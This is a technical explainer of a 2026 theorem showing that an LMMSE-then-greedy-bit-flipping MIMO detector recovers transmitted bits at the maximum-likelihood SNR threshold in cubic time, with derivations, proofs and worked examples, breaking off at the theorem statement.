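# A fast MIMO detector proved to match the maximum-likelihood threshold

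## The detection problem in multi-antenna systems

In August 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research and the University of Wisconsin–Madison announced a theorem about multiple-input multiple-output (MIMO) radio links, in which several antennas transmit at once and several others receive a mixture of the signals. The theorem states that a simple two-step detector recovers every transmitted bit at essentially the same signal-to-noise ratio as an exhaustive search through all possible messages, in a number of operations that grows only as the cube of the number of bits. The AI models GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 proved the theorem after Papailiopoulos posed the problem. *Polynomial-Time MIMO Detection at the Maximum-Likelihood Threshold* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) explains that the theorem provides a new guarantee for an old detector.

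### How the signals mix

A transmitter with several antennas can send several streams of data at the same time and on the same frequencies, which increases the data rate without using more radio spectrum. However, the streams interfere with one another. Transmissions have to be distinguishable in frequency, time or space, and systems designed to save spectrum deliberately let them overlap in some of these, as Yang and Hanzo (2015) explain in their survey *Fifty Years of MIMO Detection*. Multi-antenna (MIMO) systems rely on space to separate the streams. The separation is rather poor because devices are small and radio waves take unpredictable paths between them, so each receive antenna picks up a weighted sum of all the transmitted signals.

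Detection means working back from those sums to what the transmitter sent. A receiver can decide each symbol separately or decide all of them jointly, accounting for how each one interferes with the others. Yang and Hanzo note that joint detection typically performs much better but needs more computation, and the difficulty is how much more it needs.

The theorem concerns a standard mathematical version of the problem, the square Gaussian model:

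y = √(ρ/N)·Hx* + w

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of transmitted bits and also the number of measurements at the receiver (hence "square").
- x* is the transmitted word, a vector of N entries, each +1 or −1. The star marks it as the true word, as opposed to a candidate x.
- H is the channel matrix, with N rows and N columns. The entry in row i and column j gives the strength and sign with which transmit antenna j reaches receive antenna i. All entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers (bell-curve random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1).
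- w is the noise, N further independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per measurement.
- y is the received signal, a vector of N real numbers.
- ρ (rho) is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR.

The receiver has y, H and ρ to work with. It has neither x* nor w.

The factor √(ρ/N) makes ρ the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the average received signal power per measurement divided by the noise power, whatever the value of N. Measurement i contains the sum of N products, each a channel entry times +1 or −1. Each product has variance 1, so the sum has variance N, and multiplying it by √(ρ/N) brings its average power to ρ. The noise in the same measurement has power 1. Without the division by N, every extra transmit antenna would raise the received power, and comparisons between small and large systems would mean little.

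Papailiopoulos uses an existing model. Hansen, Hassibi and colleagues used the same equation with the same normalisation in *Near-Optimal Detection in MIMO Systems using Gibbs Sampling* (2009). A follow-up by Hassibi, Hansen and colleagues, *Optimized Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Signal Detection in MIMO Systems* (2013), states that H could in general be any matrix and that its entries are assumed to be Gaussian for the sake of the analysis.

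### The cost of a candidate, and maximum likelihood

Take any candidate word x. Had the transmitter sent x, the antennas would have received √(ρ/N)·Hx, apart from noise. The cost of x is the squared distance between that hypothetical signal and the real one:

f(x) = ‖y − √(ρ/N)·Hx‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a vector's entries. For the true word x*, the subtraction leaves only the noise w, so f(x*) = ‖w‖², which is N on average. For a wrong word, it leaves the noise plus the effect of the wrong bits.

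The case N = 2, ρ = 2 is small enough to work out by hand, and the factor √(ρ/N) equals 1. In this example, the first antenna receives 1.0 times the first bit plus 0.9 times the second, and the second antenna receives 0.4 times the first bit plus 0.7 times the second. The transmitter sends (+1, −1), which would arrive as (0.1, −0.3) without noise. The table gives the cost of each of the four candidates for two draws of the noise.

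| Candidate | Signal without noise | Cost if w = (0.3, 0.2) | Cost if w = (−0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (1.9, 1.1) | 3.69 | 5.41 |
| (+1, −1), the true word | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| (−1, +1) | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1.9, −1.1) | 6.29 | 4.33 |

With the first noise, the true word fits the received signal best. With the second, a word that is wrong in both places fits better, so a receiver that picks the best fit will choose the wrong word. More signal power would move the four noiseless signals further apart and make such errors rarer.

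Maximum-likelihood (ML) detection chooses the word with the lowest cost f(x) among all 2^N candidates. It gets its name because this word also has the highest likelihood. If the transmitter sent x, the noise must have been y − √(ρ/N)·Hx. The probability density of a standard Gaussian vector is proportional to exp(−½ × its squared length), so the likelihood of receiving y after sending x is proportional to exp(−f(x)/2), which increases as the cost decreases.

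When all words are equally likely beforehand, no detector gets the whole word right more often than the maximum-likelihood detector. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is the transmitted word, given y and H, is the likelihood of x times its prior probability, divided by a quantity that does not depend on x. With equal priors of 1/2^N, this probability, like the likelihood, is proportional to exp(−f(x)/2), so the word of lowest cost is the most probable one. For a given y and H, a detector's chance of being right is the probability of the word it returns, so it cannot do better than return the most probable word. Since this holds for every y and H, it also holds on average. *The Family of LML Detectors and the Family of LAS Detectors* (2024) states the same result for a closely related model.

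Assuming that all words are equally likely is a mild assumption here, because ML detection has the same error probability for every transmitted word. Suppose the transmitted word has −1 in position j. Reversing the sign of that bit and of every entry in column j of H leaves the received signal unchanged, and the reversed column has the same Gaussian distribution as the original. Doing this for every −1 shows that each word is as hard to detect as the word of all +1s.

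The number of candidates to search doubles with each added antenna. Ten bits give 1,024 candidates, and 64 bits give about 1.8×10^19, whereas cubic growth would give 64³, or 262,144. A processor that checked a billion candidates per second would need about 585 years to search them all for one 64-bit block. Faster chips can't keep up with this doubling, and Yang and Hanzo point out that heat and power consumption limit chips anyway. They add that even a moderately complex detector can drain a battery-powered device too quickly.

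### All the bits, or nearly all

Engineers measure a detector's errors in two ways. The bit-error rate is the fraction of bits that are wrong. The block-error rate is the fraction of blocks, here words of N bits, that contain at least one wrong bit. Exact recovery means that all N bits are right, so one wrong bit in a block of a million counts as a failure even though the bit-error rate is only one in a million.

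The gap between the bit-error rate and the block-error rate depends on N. If each bit is wrong with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, then about 6% of 64-bit blocks contain an error, as do 63% of 1,000-bit blocks and nearly all 10,000-bit blocks. Errors in real detectors are not independent, but the block-error rate is still at most N times the bit-error rate. For this bound to guarantee reliable blocks, the bit-error rate has to shrink faster than 1/N. That takes more signal power as N grows, which is why the SNR at which ML detection begins to succeed rises as about 2 log N (log is the natural logarithm throughout).

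ML detection is the best rule for exact recovery, but it does not always minimise the bit-error rate. Suppose that, given the received signal, the word (+1, +1) has probability 40%, (−1, +1) and (−1, −1) have 30% each, and (+1, −1) has almost none. ML detection returns (+1, +1). But the first bit is −1 with probability 60%, so a detector built to minimise wrong bits returns (−1, +1).

Papailiopoulos considers only exact recovery of uncoded bits, which are sent without an error-correcting code. With a code, the receiver can repair some wrong bits afterwards, which changes the question.

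### Hard in the worst case

For arbitrary channels, a shortcut that finds the most likely word without trying them all seems unlikely. Verdú (1989), in *Computational complexity of optimum multiuser detection*, studied code-division multiple access, in which several users transmit in the same band, each with their own waveform, and the receiver has to separate their signals. The problem has the same mathematical form, with a vector of unknown symbols, a known matrix that mixes them, and noise. Verdú proved that selecting the most likely data is NP-hard in the number of users, even when the users are synchronised.

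A toy channel shows where such hardness can come from. The partition problem is to decide whether N whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and it is a classic hard problem when the numbers have many digits. If the first row of H contains these numbers, the other rows are zero, and the received signal is y = 0, then the cost of a word x is, up to a constant factor, the square of the sum of the numbers with signs given by x. This cost is zero exactly when the numbers assigned +1 and those assigned −1 have equal sums. A method that quickly found the lowest-cost word for every H and every y would therefore also solve every partition problem quickly.

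A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question. It was still open in November 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

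NP-hardness does not, however, imply a running time close to 2^N. Until recently, many results in the field rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, the standard hard problem in NP, takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm, whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every such c, though still faster than any polynomial. The algorithm does not help receivers, because it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store, as Szeider (2026) calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

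### The average-case question

Worst-case hardness results like Verdú's imply that, unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time method fails on some channel and received signal, but they don't establish how common such inputs are. The partition channel above is contrived. Nearly all of its entries are zero, the rest encode a partition problem, and the received signal need not come from any transmission. In the square Gaussian model, H is random and y comes from a transmitted word x* plus a modest amount of noise. The correct answer, x*, stands out more from the other candidates as signal power increases.

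The task is also less demanding for random channels, because a detector has to return x* but may fail on a small share of channels and noise draws. It does not have to find the word that minimizes the objective on every input.

The random case may still be hard. In some random estimation problems, the data contain enough information to determine the answer, but no known fast algorithm can find it. Researchers call this a computational–statistical gap. In MIMO detection, it would be a range of SNRs in which exhaustive search recovers the word and every fast detector fails. Worst-case hardness doesn't settle whether such a gap exists, so Papailiopoulos asks whether, in the average case, a polynomial-time detector can recover the whole word at the lowest SNR at which exhaustive ML detection can.

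An event happens *with probability tending to one* if its probability, over the random draws of H and w, approaches 1 as N grows. This guarantees nothing at any particular N, and the convergence can be slow. For example, a failure probability of 1/log N tends to zero but is still 24% at N = 64 and 7% at N = 1,000,000.

*O(·)* gives an upper limit on growth and ignores constant factors. A detector takes O(N³) operations if, for all large N, the count is at most some fixed multiple of N³, whether that multiple is 6 or 6,000. For example, a count of 5N³ + 100N² is O(N³) because it is at most 6N³ from N = 100 onwards.

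A quantity is *o*(log N) if its ratio to log N tends to zero as N grows. One example is log log N, although the ratio falls slowly, from 19% at N = 10^6 to about 2% at N = 10^100. Two SNR levels that both grow like 2 log N and differ by *o*(log N) agree "to first order".

The question is whether a detector can recover x* with probability tending to one in O(N^c) operations, for some fixed power c, at an SNR that exceeds what ML detection needs by at most o(log N). By Papailiopoulos's theorem, such a detector exists for the square Gaussian model, with c = 3.

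## The signal strength at which maximum likelihood begins to work

ML detection starts to recover whole words at an SNR of about 2 log N, and this is the threshold a fast detector has to match. The threshold is there mainly because the transmitted word x* has N neighbours, the words that differ from it in a single bit. ML detection returns the word with the highest likelihood, so it fails whenever any neighbour has a higher likelihood than x*.

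### The chance that one wrong bit looks better

For the true word, the received signal minus the noiseless signal is just the noise w. Flipping bit i turns this difference into w + 2√(ρ/N)·h_i, where h_i is column i of H times the sign of the transmitted bit. Expanding the squared length gives the change in cost:

f(x* with bit i flipped) − f(x*) = 4[(ρ/N)‖h_i‖² + √(ρ/N)·h_i·w]

Here h_i·w is the sum of the products of matching entries of h_i and w. In the earlier two-antenna example with noise (0.3, 0.2), ρ/N is 1 and h_1 is (1.0, 0.4). The formula gives 4 × (1.16 + 0.38) = 6.16, which equals the difference between the costs of 6.29 and 0.13 in that example's table.

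The first term in the bracket is always positive and grows with the signal power. The second can have either sign, and the neighbour wins when it is negative enough to outweigh the first. For a given column h_i, h_i·w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖h_i‖, so the neighbour wins with probability Q(√(ρ/N)·‖h_i‖), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. Since ‖h_i‖² is a sum of N squared standard Gaussians, it is close to N when N is large, and the probability is then about Q(√ρ).

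With N neighbours, the expected number that beat the true word is about N·Q(√ρ). ML detection should start to fail where this number is around 1. For large t, Q(t) is close to e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)), so the condition is

N·e^(−ρ/2)/√(2πρ) = 1, or equivalently ρ = 2 log N − log(2πρ).

The unknown ρ still appears on the right, but only inside a logarithm, so a rough value is good enough there. Putting in 2 log N gives

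ρ ≈ 2 log N − log log N − log(4π),

where the last term is a constant, about 2.5. The exponential in the Gaussian tail produces 2 log N, and the factor 1/√ρ in front of it produces the correction −log log N. Papailiopoulos gives this calculation as a heuristic for the threshold, and methods from statistical physics predict the same scale.

### The threshold in numbers

For three values of N, the table gives 2 log N, its value in decibels (10 times the base-10 logarithm of ρ), and the expected number of better neighbours at that SNR. The last column gives the lower SNR at which N·Q(√ρ) is exactly 1.

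| N | 2 log N | N·Q(√ρ) at ρ = 2 log N | The same, allowing for varying column lengths | ρ where N·Q(√ρ) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.3 (9.2 dB) | 0.13 | 0.17 | 4.6 (6.7 dB) |
| 1,024 | 13.9 (11.4 dB) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 9.6 (9.8 dB) |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 (14.4 dB) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 22.6 (13.5 dB) |

At ρ = 2 log N, the expected number is close to 1/√(4π log N), which falls so slowly that it drops below 0.01 only when N is around 10^346. ML detection therefore succeeds with probability tending to one as N grows, but at any size an engineer could build, it would fail on several percent of blocks. A little more power helps far more than a larger N. At N = 1,024, one extra decibel cuts the expected number from 0.10 to about 0.015.

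Variation in column length matters at small N because short columns raise the chance of a better neighbour more than long columns lower it. At N = 64, the squared length typically varies by about 18% around its mean. The chance of producing a better neighbour is 0.20% for a column of average length, 0.44% for one whose squared length is 18% below the mean, and 0.09% for one 18% above. Averaging over all lengths replaces the Gaussian tail with the tail of Student's t distribution with N degrees of freedom, which gives the fourth column of the table.

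The two SNR columns agree to first order, but they still differ considerably at realistic sizes. The gap is 2.5 dB at N = 64 and 0.9 dB at N = one million.

### Rivals with more than one wrong bit

A word with more than one wrong bit can also fit the received signal better than the true word. In the two-antenna example with the second noise draw, the word with both bits wrong fit best, while both neighbours fit much worse than the true word. The two signed columns, (1.0, 0.4) and (−0.9, −0.7), nearly cancel, so reversing both bits hardly changes the signal. Long random columns rarely cancel because they are nearly perpendicular. The sum of k of them has squared length close to kN, and a word with k wrong bits fits better than the true word with probability about Q(√(kρ)).

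At most N^k/k! words have k wrong bits. At ρ = 2 log N, the growth in their number almost exactly cancels the fall in each one's chance of being better, and the expected number of better words is about 1/(k!·√(4πk log N)). For N = 1,000,000 this is roughly 0.07 for one wrong bit, 0.03 for two and 0.007 for three. The estimate applies only while k is small compared with N.

Hansen, Hassibi and colleagues covered every k in *Near-Optimal Detection in MIMO Systems using Gibbs Sampling*. They needed the result because their analysis of a randomised detector assumes that ML detection returns the transmitted word. They averaged over both the channel and the noise, and bounded the chance that a particular word with k wrong bits wins by (1 + ρk/N)^(−N/2). The union bound, which says that the probability of at least one event is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, then gives

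P(ML fails) ≤ Σ C(N,k)·(1 + ρk/N)^(−N/2), summed over k from 1 to N,

where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of N.

Words with a fixed fraction of their bits wrong become negligible at a constant ρ. For example, fewer than 2^N words have k = N/2 errors, and each fits the received signal better than the transmitted word with probability at most (1 + ρ/2)^(−N/2), so their total contribution vanishes for any constant ρ above 6. Words with a single wrong bit require a stronger signal, because their contribution is about N·e^(−ρ/2), which is small only when ρ exceeds 2 log N.

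Hansen, Hassibi and colleagues concluded that the ML error probability vanishes if ρ > 2 log N, and noted that they had only sketched the proof. However, their single-bit term equals 1 at ρ = 2 log N, so the bound does not vanish there. The later *Optimized Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Signal Detection in MIMO Systems* states the condition more carefully as ρ > 2 log N + f(N), where f(N) must tend to infinity but can do so arbitrarily slowly. The single-bit term is then at most about e^(−f(N)/2), which vanishes.

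In the abstract of *MCMC methods for integer least-squares problems*, published between the two, Hassibi, Dimakis and Papailiopoulos (2010) write that the SNR "must scale at least as" 2 log N plus such a growing term, but the extra term isn't necessary. Papailiopoulos (2026) proves that ML detection succeeds at every ρ ≥ 2 log N. This follows from his proof that the fast detector succeeds in the same range, since ML detection is at least as reliable on average and has the same error probability for every word.

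These earlier papers gave an SNR that is sufficient for ML detection but did not prove that ML detection fails at lower SNRs. The true threshold might therefore have been well below 2 log N, and a fast detector that worked at 2 log N might still have needed far more power than exhaustive search.

### The proof that ML detection fails below the threshold

The second half of Papailiopoulos's theorem supplies the missing proof. Let s_N be any sequence that tends to infinity more slowly than log N, and set

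ρ₀ = 2 log N − log log N − s_N.

The probability that the true word has the lowest cost tends to zero at every SNR up to ρ₀ and for every transmitted word. The slowly growing s_N provides the margin that makes failure almost certain rather than just likely.

The heuristic above is not a proof, because it treats all columns as if they had the same length and counts better neighbours only on average. The average could be large even if there were usually no better neighbours, as long as there were occasionally a great many. This is a concern here because all N comparisons involve the same noise vector, so they are not independent.

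Proving failure at ρ₀ also proves it at every lower SNR. Dividing the bracket in the cost formula by √ρ leaves √ρ·‖h_i‖²/N + h_i·w/√N, which can only decrease as ρ decreases. So if a neighbour has a lower cost than the true word at ρ₀, it still does when the SNR is lower and the channel and noise are the same.

The next step is to condition on the noise, that is, to hold w fixed and let only the channel vary. Each comparison then depends on its own column of H and no other. The columns are independent, so the N comparisons become independent too. Write g for the component of a column along the direction of w, g = h_i·w/‖w‖. With w fixed, g is a standard Gaussian number, and the neighbour wins exactly when

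g < −√(ρ₀/N)·‖h_i‖²/‖w‖.

If both squared lengths were exactly N, the right-hand side would be −√ρ₀. Papailiopoulos allows the noise's squared length to fall below N, and the column's to exceed N, by a relative error of up to N^(−1/4). Within those limits, for all large N, the neighbour has the higher likelihood whenever g lies in an interval of width 1/√ρ₀ whose upper end is −(1 + 5N^(−1/4))√ρ₀, just below −√ρ₀.

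The probability of an interval is at least its width times the smallest density in it. Across this one the Gaussian density falls by a factor of about e, so g lands in it with probability at least about

(1/e)·φ(√ρ₀)/√ρ₀,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Up to the constant 1/e, this is the same as Q(√ρ₀) for large N. The width 1/√ρ₀ matters because it preserves the factor that produced −log log N. A cruder estimate would have lost that correction.

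The column's length depends on g, because g is one component of the column and a very negative g makes the column longer. Papailiopoulos avoids having to describe this dependence by subtracting the probability that the column is too long from the probability that g lies in the interval. The subtracted probability is at most 2·e^(−√N/8), which is eventually negligible because the probability that g lies in the interval shrinks more slowly than 1/N.

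Let p be the resulting lower bound on the chance that a given neighbour fits the received signal better than the true word. By independence, the chance that none of the N neighbours does so is at most (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−Np). At ρ₀, Np is about (1/e)·e^(s_N/2)/√(4π), which tends to infinity because s_N does. The argument does not apply if the noise vector is too short, but the probability of that is also at most 2·e^(−√N/8). So, with probability tending to one, at least one neighbour fits better than the true word.

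The proof describes the limit of large N and is a poor guide to particular sizes. It requires 10·N^(−1/4)·ρ₀ to be small, but at N = 1,000,000 and ρ = 20 this is still about 6. The direct estimate is more informative there, giving an expected 3.9 better neighbours, so ML detection fails on at least about 98% of blocks.

### Why no other detector does better

When all words are equally likely, no detector has a higher average success probability than maximum-likelihood (ML) detection. Since ML's success probability tends to zero below ρ₀, so does the average success probability of every other detector, whatever its running time and even if it makes random choices.

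This statement has to be about average or worst-case error, because a detector can always favour one word. A receiver that ignores its antennas and returns all +1s is right when the transmitter sends all +1s and wrong on every other word. For any detector, the error probability on its worst word is at least its average error probability over all words, so the worst-word error probability also tends to one. Papailiopoulos states this as a minimax result, that below ρ₀ even the smallest worst-word error probability any detector can achieve tends to one.

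Exhaustive search succeeds when the signal strength is above 2 log N, and no method succeeds below ρ₀. These thresholds have the same leading term, so a detector that works from 2 log N upwards has the best possible first-order threshold.

### Between the two boundaries

The proven boundaries are log log N + s_N apart, which is o(log N). The log log N term alone is 1.4 (about 0.8 dB) at N = 64 and 2.6 (about 0.4 dB) at N = 1,000,000. Papailiopoulos does not determine exactly how the success probability of ML detection rises from 0 to 1 between these boundaries.

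Part of the answer follows from the neighbours. Write the SNR as

ρ = 2 log N − log log N − log(4π) + 2x

for a fixed number x. The expected number of better neighbours then tends to e^(−x), and the probability that there are none tends to exp(−e^(−x)). This limits how often ML detection can succeed. At x = 0 it succeeds on at most about 37% of blocks, and at x = 3 on at most about 95%.

The full transition from failure to success is known for a different detector, the box relaxation. This detector lets each bit take any value between −1 and 1, minimises the cost function over those values, and rounds the result to signs. *The Limiting Poisson Law of Massive MIMO Detection with Box Relaxation* (Hu and Lu, 2020) proves that near the detector's threshold the number of wrong bits follows a Poisson distribution, which usually describes counts of rare, nearly independent events. The probability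 of no errors tends to the same function, exp(−e^(−x)), around a threshold whose leading term is 4 log N.

A matching result for ML detection would have to show that, when no word with one wrong bit beats the true word, words with more wrong bits almost never do either. The union bound cannot show this at ρ = 2 log N − log log N, because the expected number of words with two wrong bits that beat the true word grows like √(log N), even though most channel and noise draws may produce none. Rare draws inflate this average, because one unusually bad column can combine with many harmless ones to produce such words.

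## How the two-step detector works

The detector in the theorem first makes a quick linear guess at the transmitted word and then corrects it one bit at a time. Both steps appeared earlier in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Performance of LAS Algorithm for Large-MIMO Detection* (Mohammed, Chockalingam and Rajan, 2008), whose detector can start from the same linear estimate and also changes whichever symbol lowers the objective function most. For ±1 bits, the version Papailiopoulos analyses differs from the 2008 detector mainly in when it stops.

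### Step 1: a linear guess, rounded to signs

The receiver computes

b = √(N/ρ)·(HᵀH + (N/ρ)I)⁻¹Hᵀy

Here Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The result is a vector of N real numbers. The receiver replaces each entry with its sign, so 1.33 becomes +1 and −0.17 becomes −1. An entry of exactly zero becomes +1, though such an entry has probability zero when the channels and noise are Gaussian.

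The vector b is the linear minimum mean-square error (LMMSE) estimate. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, b has the smallest average squared error of all estimates obtained by multiplying y by a matrix.

Without the regularising term (N/ρ)I, the formula reduces to √(N/ρ)·H⁻¹y, which undoes the mixing exactly and would return x* if there were no noise. Engineers call this zero-forcing because it forces the interference between bits to zero. It works very badly in a square system. To remove the other N − 1 bits from its estimate of one bit, it can use only the part of the received signal perpendicular to those bits' columns of H. The received signal has N dimensions, so a single direction is left. Along that direction, the wanted bit has average power ρ/N and the noise has power 1. At N = 1,024 and ρ = 2 log N, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.014, and about 46% of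 the rounded bits are wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The regularising term stops the estimate from growing large in order to fit the noise. Among all real vectors x, b is the one that minimises

f(x) + ‖x‖²,

the cost plus the squared length of x. Every genuine word has squared length N, whereas a zero-forcing estimate can be far longer because it has divided the noise by very small numbers. With the penalty, the estimate keeps some interference from other bits and picks up much less noise in return. In the same setting, with N = 1,024, the standard large-system formula for LMMSE gives about 4% wrong bits. A later part of the proof shows that this fraction tends to zero as N grows.

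The term's size, N/ρ, sets the balance between interference and noise. When the signal is very strong, the term is small and b is close to the zero-forcing estimate. When the signal is very weak, the term is much larger than HᵀH and b is nearly proportional to Hᵀy, the output of the matched filter, which compares the received signal with each column of H and ignores interference. The term also guarantees that the matrix in the formula has an inverse, even when H does not.

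Silva, Marinello Filho and Abrão (2018), in *Sequential Likelihood Ascent Search Detector for Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated bit flipping from all three starting points. With 32 transmit and 32 receive antennas at 15 dB, about 0.005% of the bits were wrong when the search started from the LMMSE estimate, and about 0.06% when it started from the matched filter. Zero-forcing gave the worst starting estimate at 15 dB, and flipping did not make up the difference. At very high SNR, the error rate from the matched filter start levelled off near 0.1%, while the rates from the other two starts fell to between 0.001% and 0.0001%. These error rates do not apply to the square Gaussian model, because the simulated channel was complex-valued and gave the receiver two real measurements per bit.

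### Step 2: flip the bit that helps most

The second step works with the cost f(x). The gain of bit i is the amount by which flipping it lowers the cost:

Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped).

A negative gain means the flip would raise the cost. The receiver computes all N gains, flips the bit with the largest one, and repeats. *The Family of LML Detectors and the Family of LAS Detectors* calls this selection rule "fastest metric descent". The receiver can compute only the cost, not which bits are wrong, so it sometimes flips a correct bit because doing so lowers the cost most.

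In 量子位's *GPT-5.6和Fable联手，解决了一道悬了25年的数学难题* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's plain-language account of the theorem, the search stops when no flip lowers the cost. The actual detector has two stopping rules:

- It stops when no gain reaches 1/N, even if some gains are positive.
- It stops after 4N⌈log₂N⌉ flips in any case and returns the word it has at that point. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, so the limit is 1,536 flips for N = 64.

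The first rule alone would make the search finite. Each flip lowers the cost by at least 1/N, and the cost cannot fall below zero, so the number of flips is at most N times the starting cost. But the starting cost depends on the channel and the noise and has no upper limit, so the second rule fixes a maximum running time in advance, whatever the antennas receive. The proof shows that, with probability tending to one, every wrong word the search visits has a flip that lowers the cost by well over 1/N, and the search reaches the true word before the limit, so neither rule stops it too early.

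### The full procedure

For N of at least 2, the detector takes H, y and ρ and does the following.

1. Set a = √(ρ/N), and compute the matrix G = HᵀH and the vector z = Hᵀy.
2. Solve the linear system (G + (N/ρ)I)u = z. Set each xᵢ to +1 if uᵢ is zero or positive, and to −1 otherwise. (The vector b is u multiplied by the positive number √(N/ρ), so the signs are the same.)
3. Compute q = z − aGx.
4. For every bit j, compute the gain Δⱼ = −4a·xⱼ·qⱼ − 4a²·Gⱼⱼ.
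5. If the largest gain is below 1/N, return x.
6. Otherwise, let i be the bit with the largest gain, or the first such bit if there is a tie. Add 2a·xᵢ times column i of G to q, and then reverse the sign of xᵢ.
7. If the number of flips has reached 4N⌈log₂N⌉, return x. Otherwise go back to line 4.

The formula for the gain extends the earlier one for flipping a bit of the true word. The residual, r = y − aHx, which is what remains of the received signal after subtracting the signal that x would have produced, takes the place of the noise. Flipping bit j adds 2a·xⱼ times column j of H to the residual, and the cost rises by

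4a·xⱼ·qⱼ + 4a²·Gⱼⱼ,

where qⱼ is the inner product of column j with the residual (the sum of the products of matching entries) and Gⱼⱼ is the squared length of column j. The gain is this amount with its sign reversed.

### Why the total is O(N³)

The vector q and the matrix G reduce the computation needed for each flip. Evaluating one neighbour from scratch takes about N² operations, so comparing all N neighbours would take about N³ per flip. Storing the residual would reduce this to N inner products of length N, or about N² operations per flip. With up to 4N⌈log₂N⌉ flips, the total would still be O(N³ log N), which is slightly too slow for the theorem.

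Storing q and G removes another factor of N. The entries of G are the inner products between the columns of H. When a flip adds a multiple of column i of H to the residual, every inner product in q changes by the same multiple of the matching entry in column i of G. Updating q therefore takes one pass through N numbers, and computing the gains and finding the largest takes another. Each flip takes O(N) operations, and the whole search takes O(N² log N).

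Step 1 takes more computation than the search, because computing G and solving the linear system each take O(N³) operations. The search reuses G and adds O(N² log N) operations, so the total is O(N³).

At small sizes, the search may take as much computation as step 1, or more. The table assumes that the receiver uses the symmetry of G to reduce step 1 to about ⅔N³ multiplications, and that each flip takes about 2N multiplications.

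| N | Flip limit | Multiplications in step 1 | Multiplications in step 2 at the flip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,536 | 175,000 | 197,000 |
| 1,024 | 40,960 | 716 million | 84 million |
| 16,384 | 917,504 | 2.9 trillion | 30 billion |

The last column is a worst case. A start with five wrong bits can reach the true word in five flips.

Vardhan, Mohammed and colleagues (2008), in *Large MIMO Detection*, also updated their search using one column of the matrix per flip, and estimated an average complexity of order N³ for a square system. Their estimate relied on simulations in which the number of search steps grew roughly in proportion to N. The two-step detector's flip limit instead bounds the number of steps for every input.

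### A worked example

Take N = 2 and ρ = 2, so that a = 1 and N/ρ = 1. The channel is

H = [[2, 1], [1, 1]],

with the first row listed first. The transmitter sends (+1, +1), which would arrive as (3, 2) without noise. The noise is (1, −2.5), so the receiver gets y = (4, −0.5).

For step 1 the receiver needs G = [[5, 3], [3, 2]] and z = (7.5, 3.5). Adding the identity matrix to G gives [[6, 3], [3, 3]], and solving the linear system gives b = (1.33, −0.17). This rounds to (+1, −1), so the second bit is wrong.

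Zero-forcing would have given (4.5, −5), which rounds to the same word but is much further from any valid word. The true second bit is +1, and the noise alone moves the zero-forcing estimate of it by −6. In the LMMSE estimate, the regularising term shrinks the bit's own contribution from 1 to 0.33 and adds 0.33 from the first bit, but the noise moves the estimate by only −0.83, so the sign is wrong by a small margin.

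At (+1, −1) the residual is (3, −0.5), so the cost is 9.25. The inner products are q = (5.5, 2.5), and the gains are

Δ₁ = −4 × 5.5 − 4 × 5 = −42

Δ₂ = 4 × 2.5 − 4 × 2 = 2.

The cutoff 1/N is 0.5, so the receiver flips bit 2 and reaches (+1, +1), where the objective value is 7.25. The update subtracts twice the second column of G from q, which becomes (−0.5, −1.5). The new gains are −18 and −2, so either flip would raise the objective value. The search stops and returns the true word, having used one of the eight flips allowed for N = 2.

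### Why the start matters

A poor starting point can leave the same search stuck on a wrong word. In another example with the same channel and SNR, the transmitter sends (−1, +1) and the receiver gets y = (−0.2, −0.1). The table gives the cost of every word for both received signals.

| Word | Signal without noise | Cost if y = (4, −0.5) | Cost if y = (−0.2, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (3, 2) | 7.25 | 14.65 |
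| (+1, −1) | (1, 0) | 9.25 | 1.45 |
| (−1, +1) | (−1, 0) | 25.25 | 0.65 |
| (−1, −1) | (−3, −2) | 51.25 | 11.45 |

In the last column, the true word (−1, +1) has the lowest cost, 0.65. A search that starts at (+1, −1), where the cost is 1.45, stops immediately because flipping the first bit would raise the cost to 11.45 and flipping the second would raise it to 14.65. To reach the true word, the search would have to flip both bits at once, which the detector does not do.

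The LMMSE estimate is (−0.07, −0.03), which rounds to (−1, −1). The objective being minimized is 11.45 at this word, nearly eight times its value at the word where the other search got stuck. This word is still the better start because only its second bit is wrong. Flipping that bit has a gain of 10.8 and gives the true word.

Flipping the first bit from (−1, −1) gains almost as much, 10, although that bit is already correct. Vardhan and colleagues checked the bits in turn and accepted any flip that lowered the cost. If the search checked the first bit first here, it would move to (+1, −1) and get stuck. Comparing all the gains before flipping avoids this trap, but choosing the largest gain does not always avoid traps, as the search from (+1, −1) shows. The proof has to show that a large random channel has no traps near the true word and that the search stays near it.

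### What the theorem guarantees

Write x̂ for the word that the detector returns. Part (a) of Papailiopoulos's Theorem 2.1 states that, in the square Gaussian model,

lim (N → ∞) sup P(x̂ ≠ x*) = 0,

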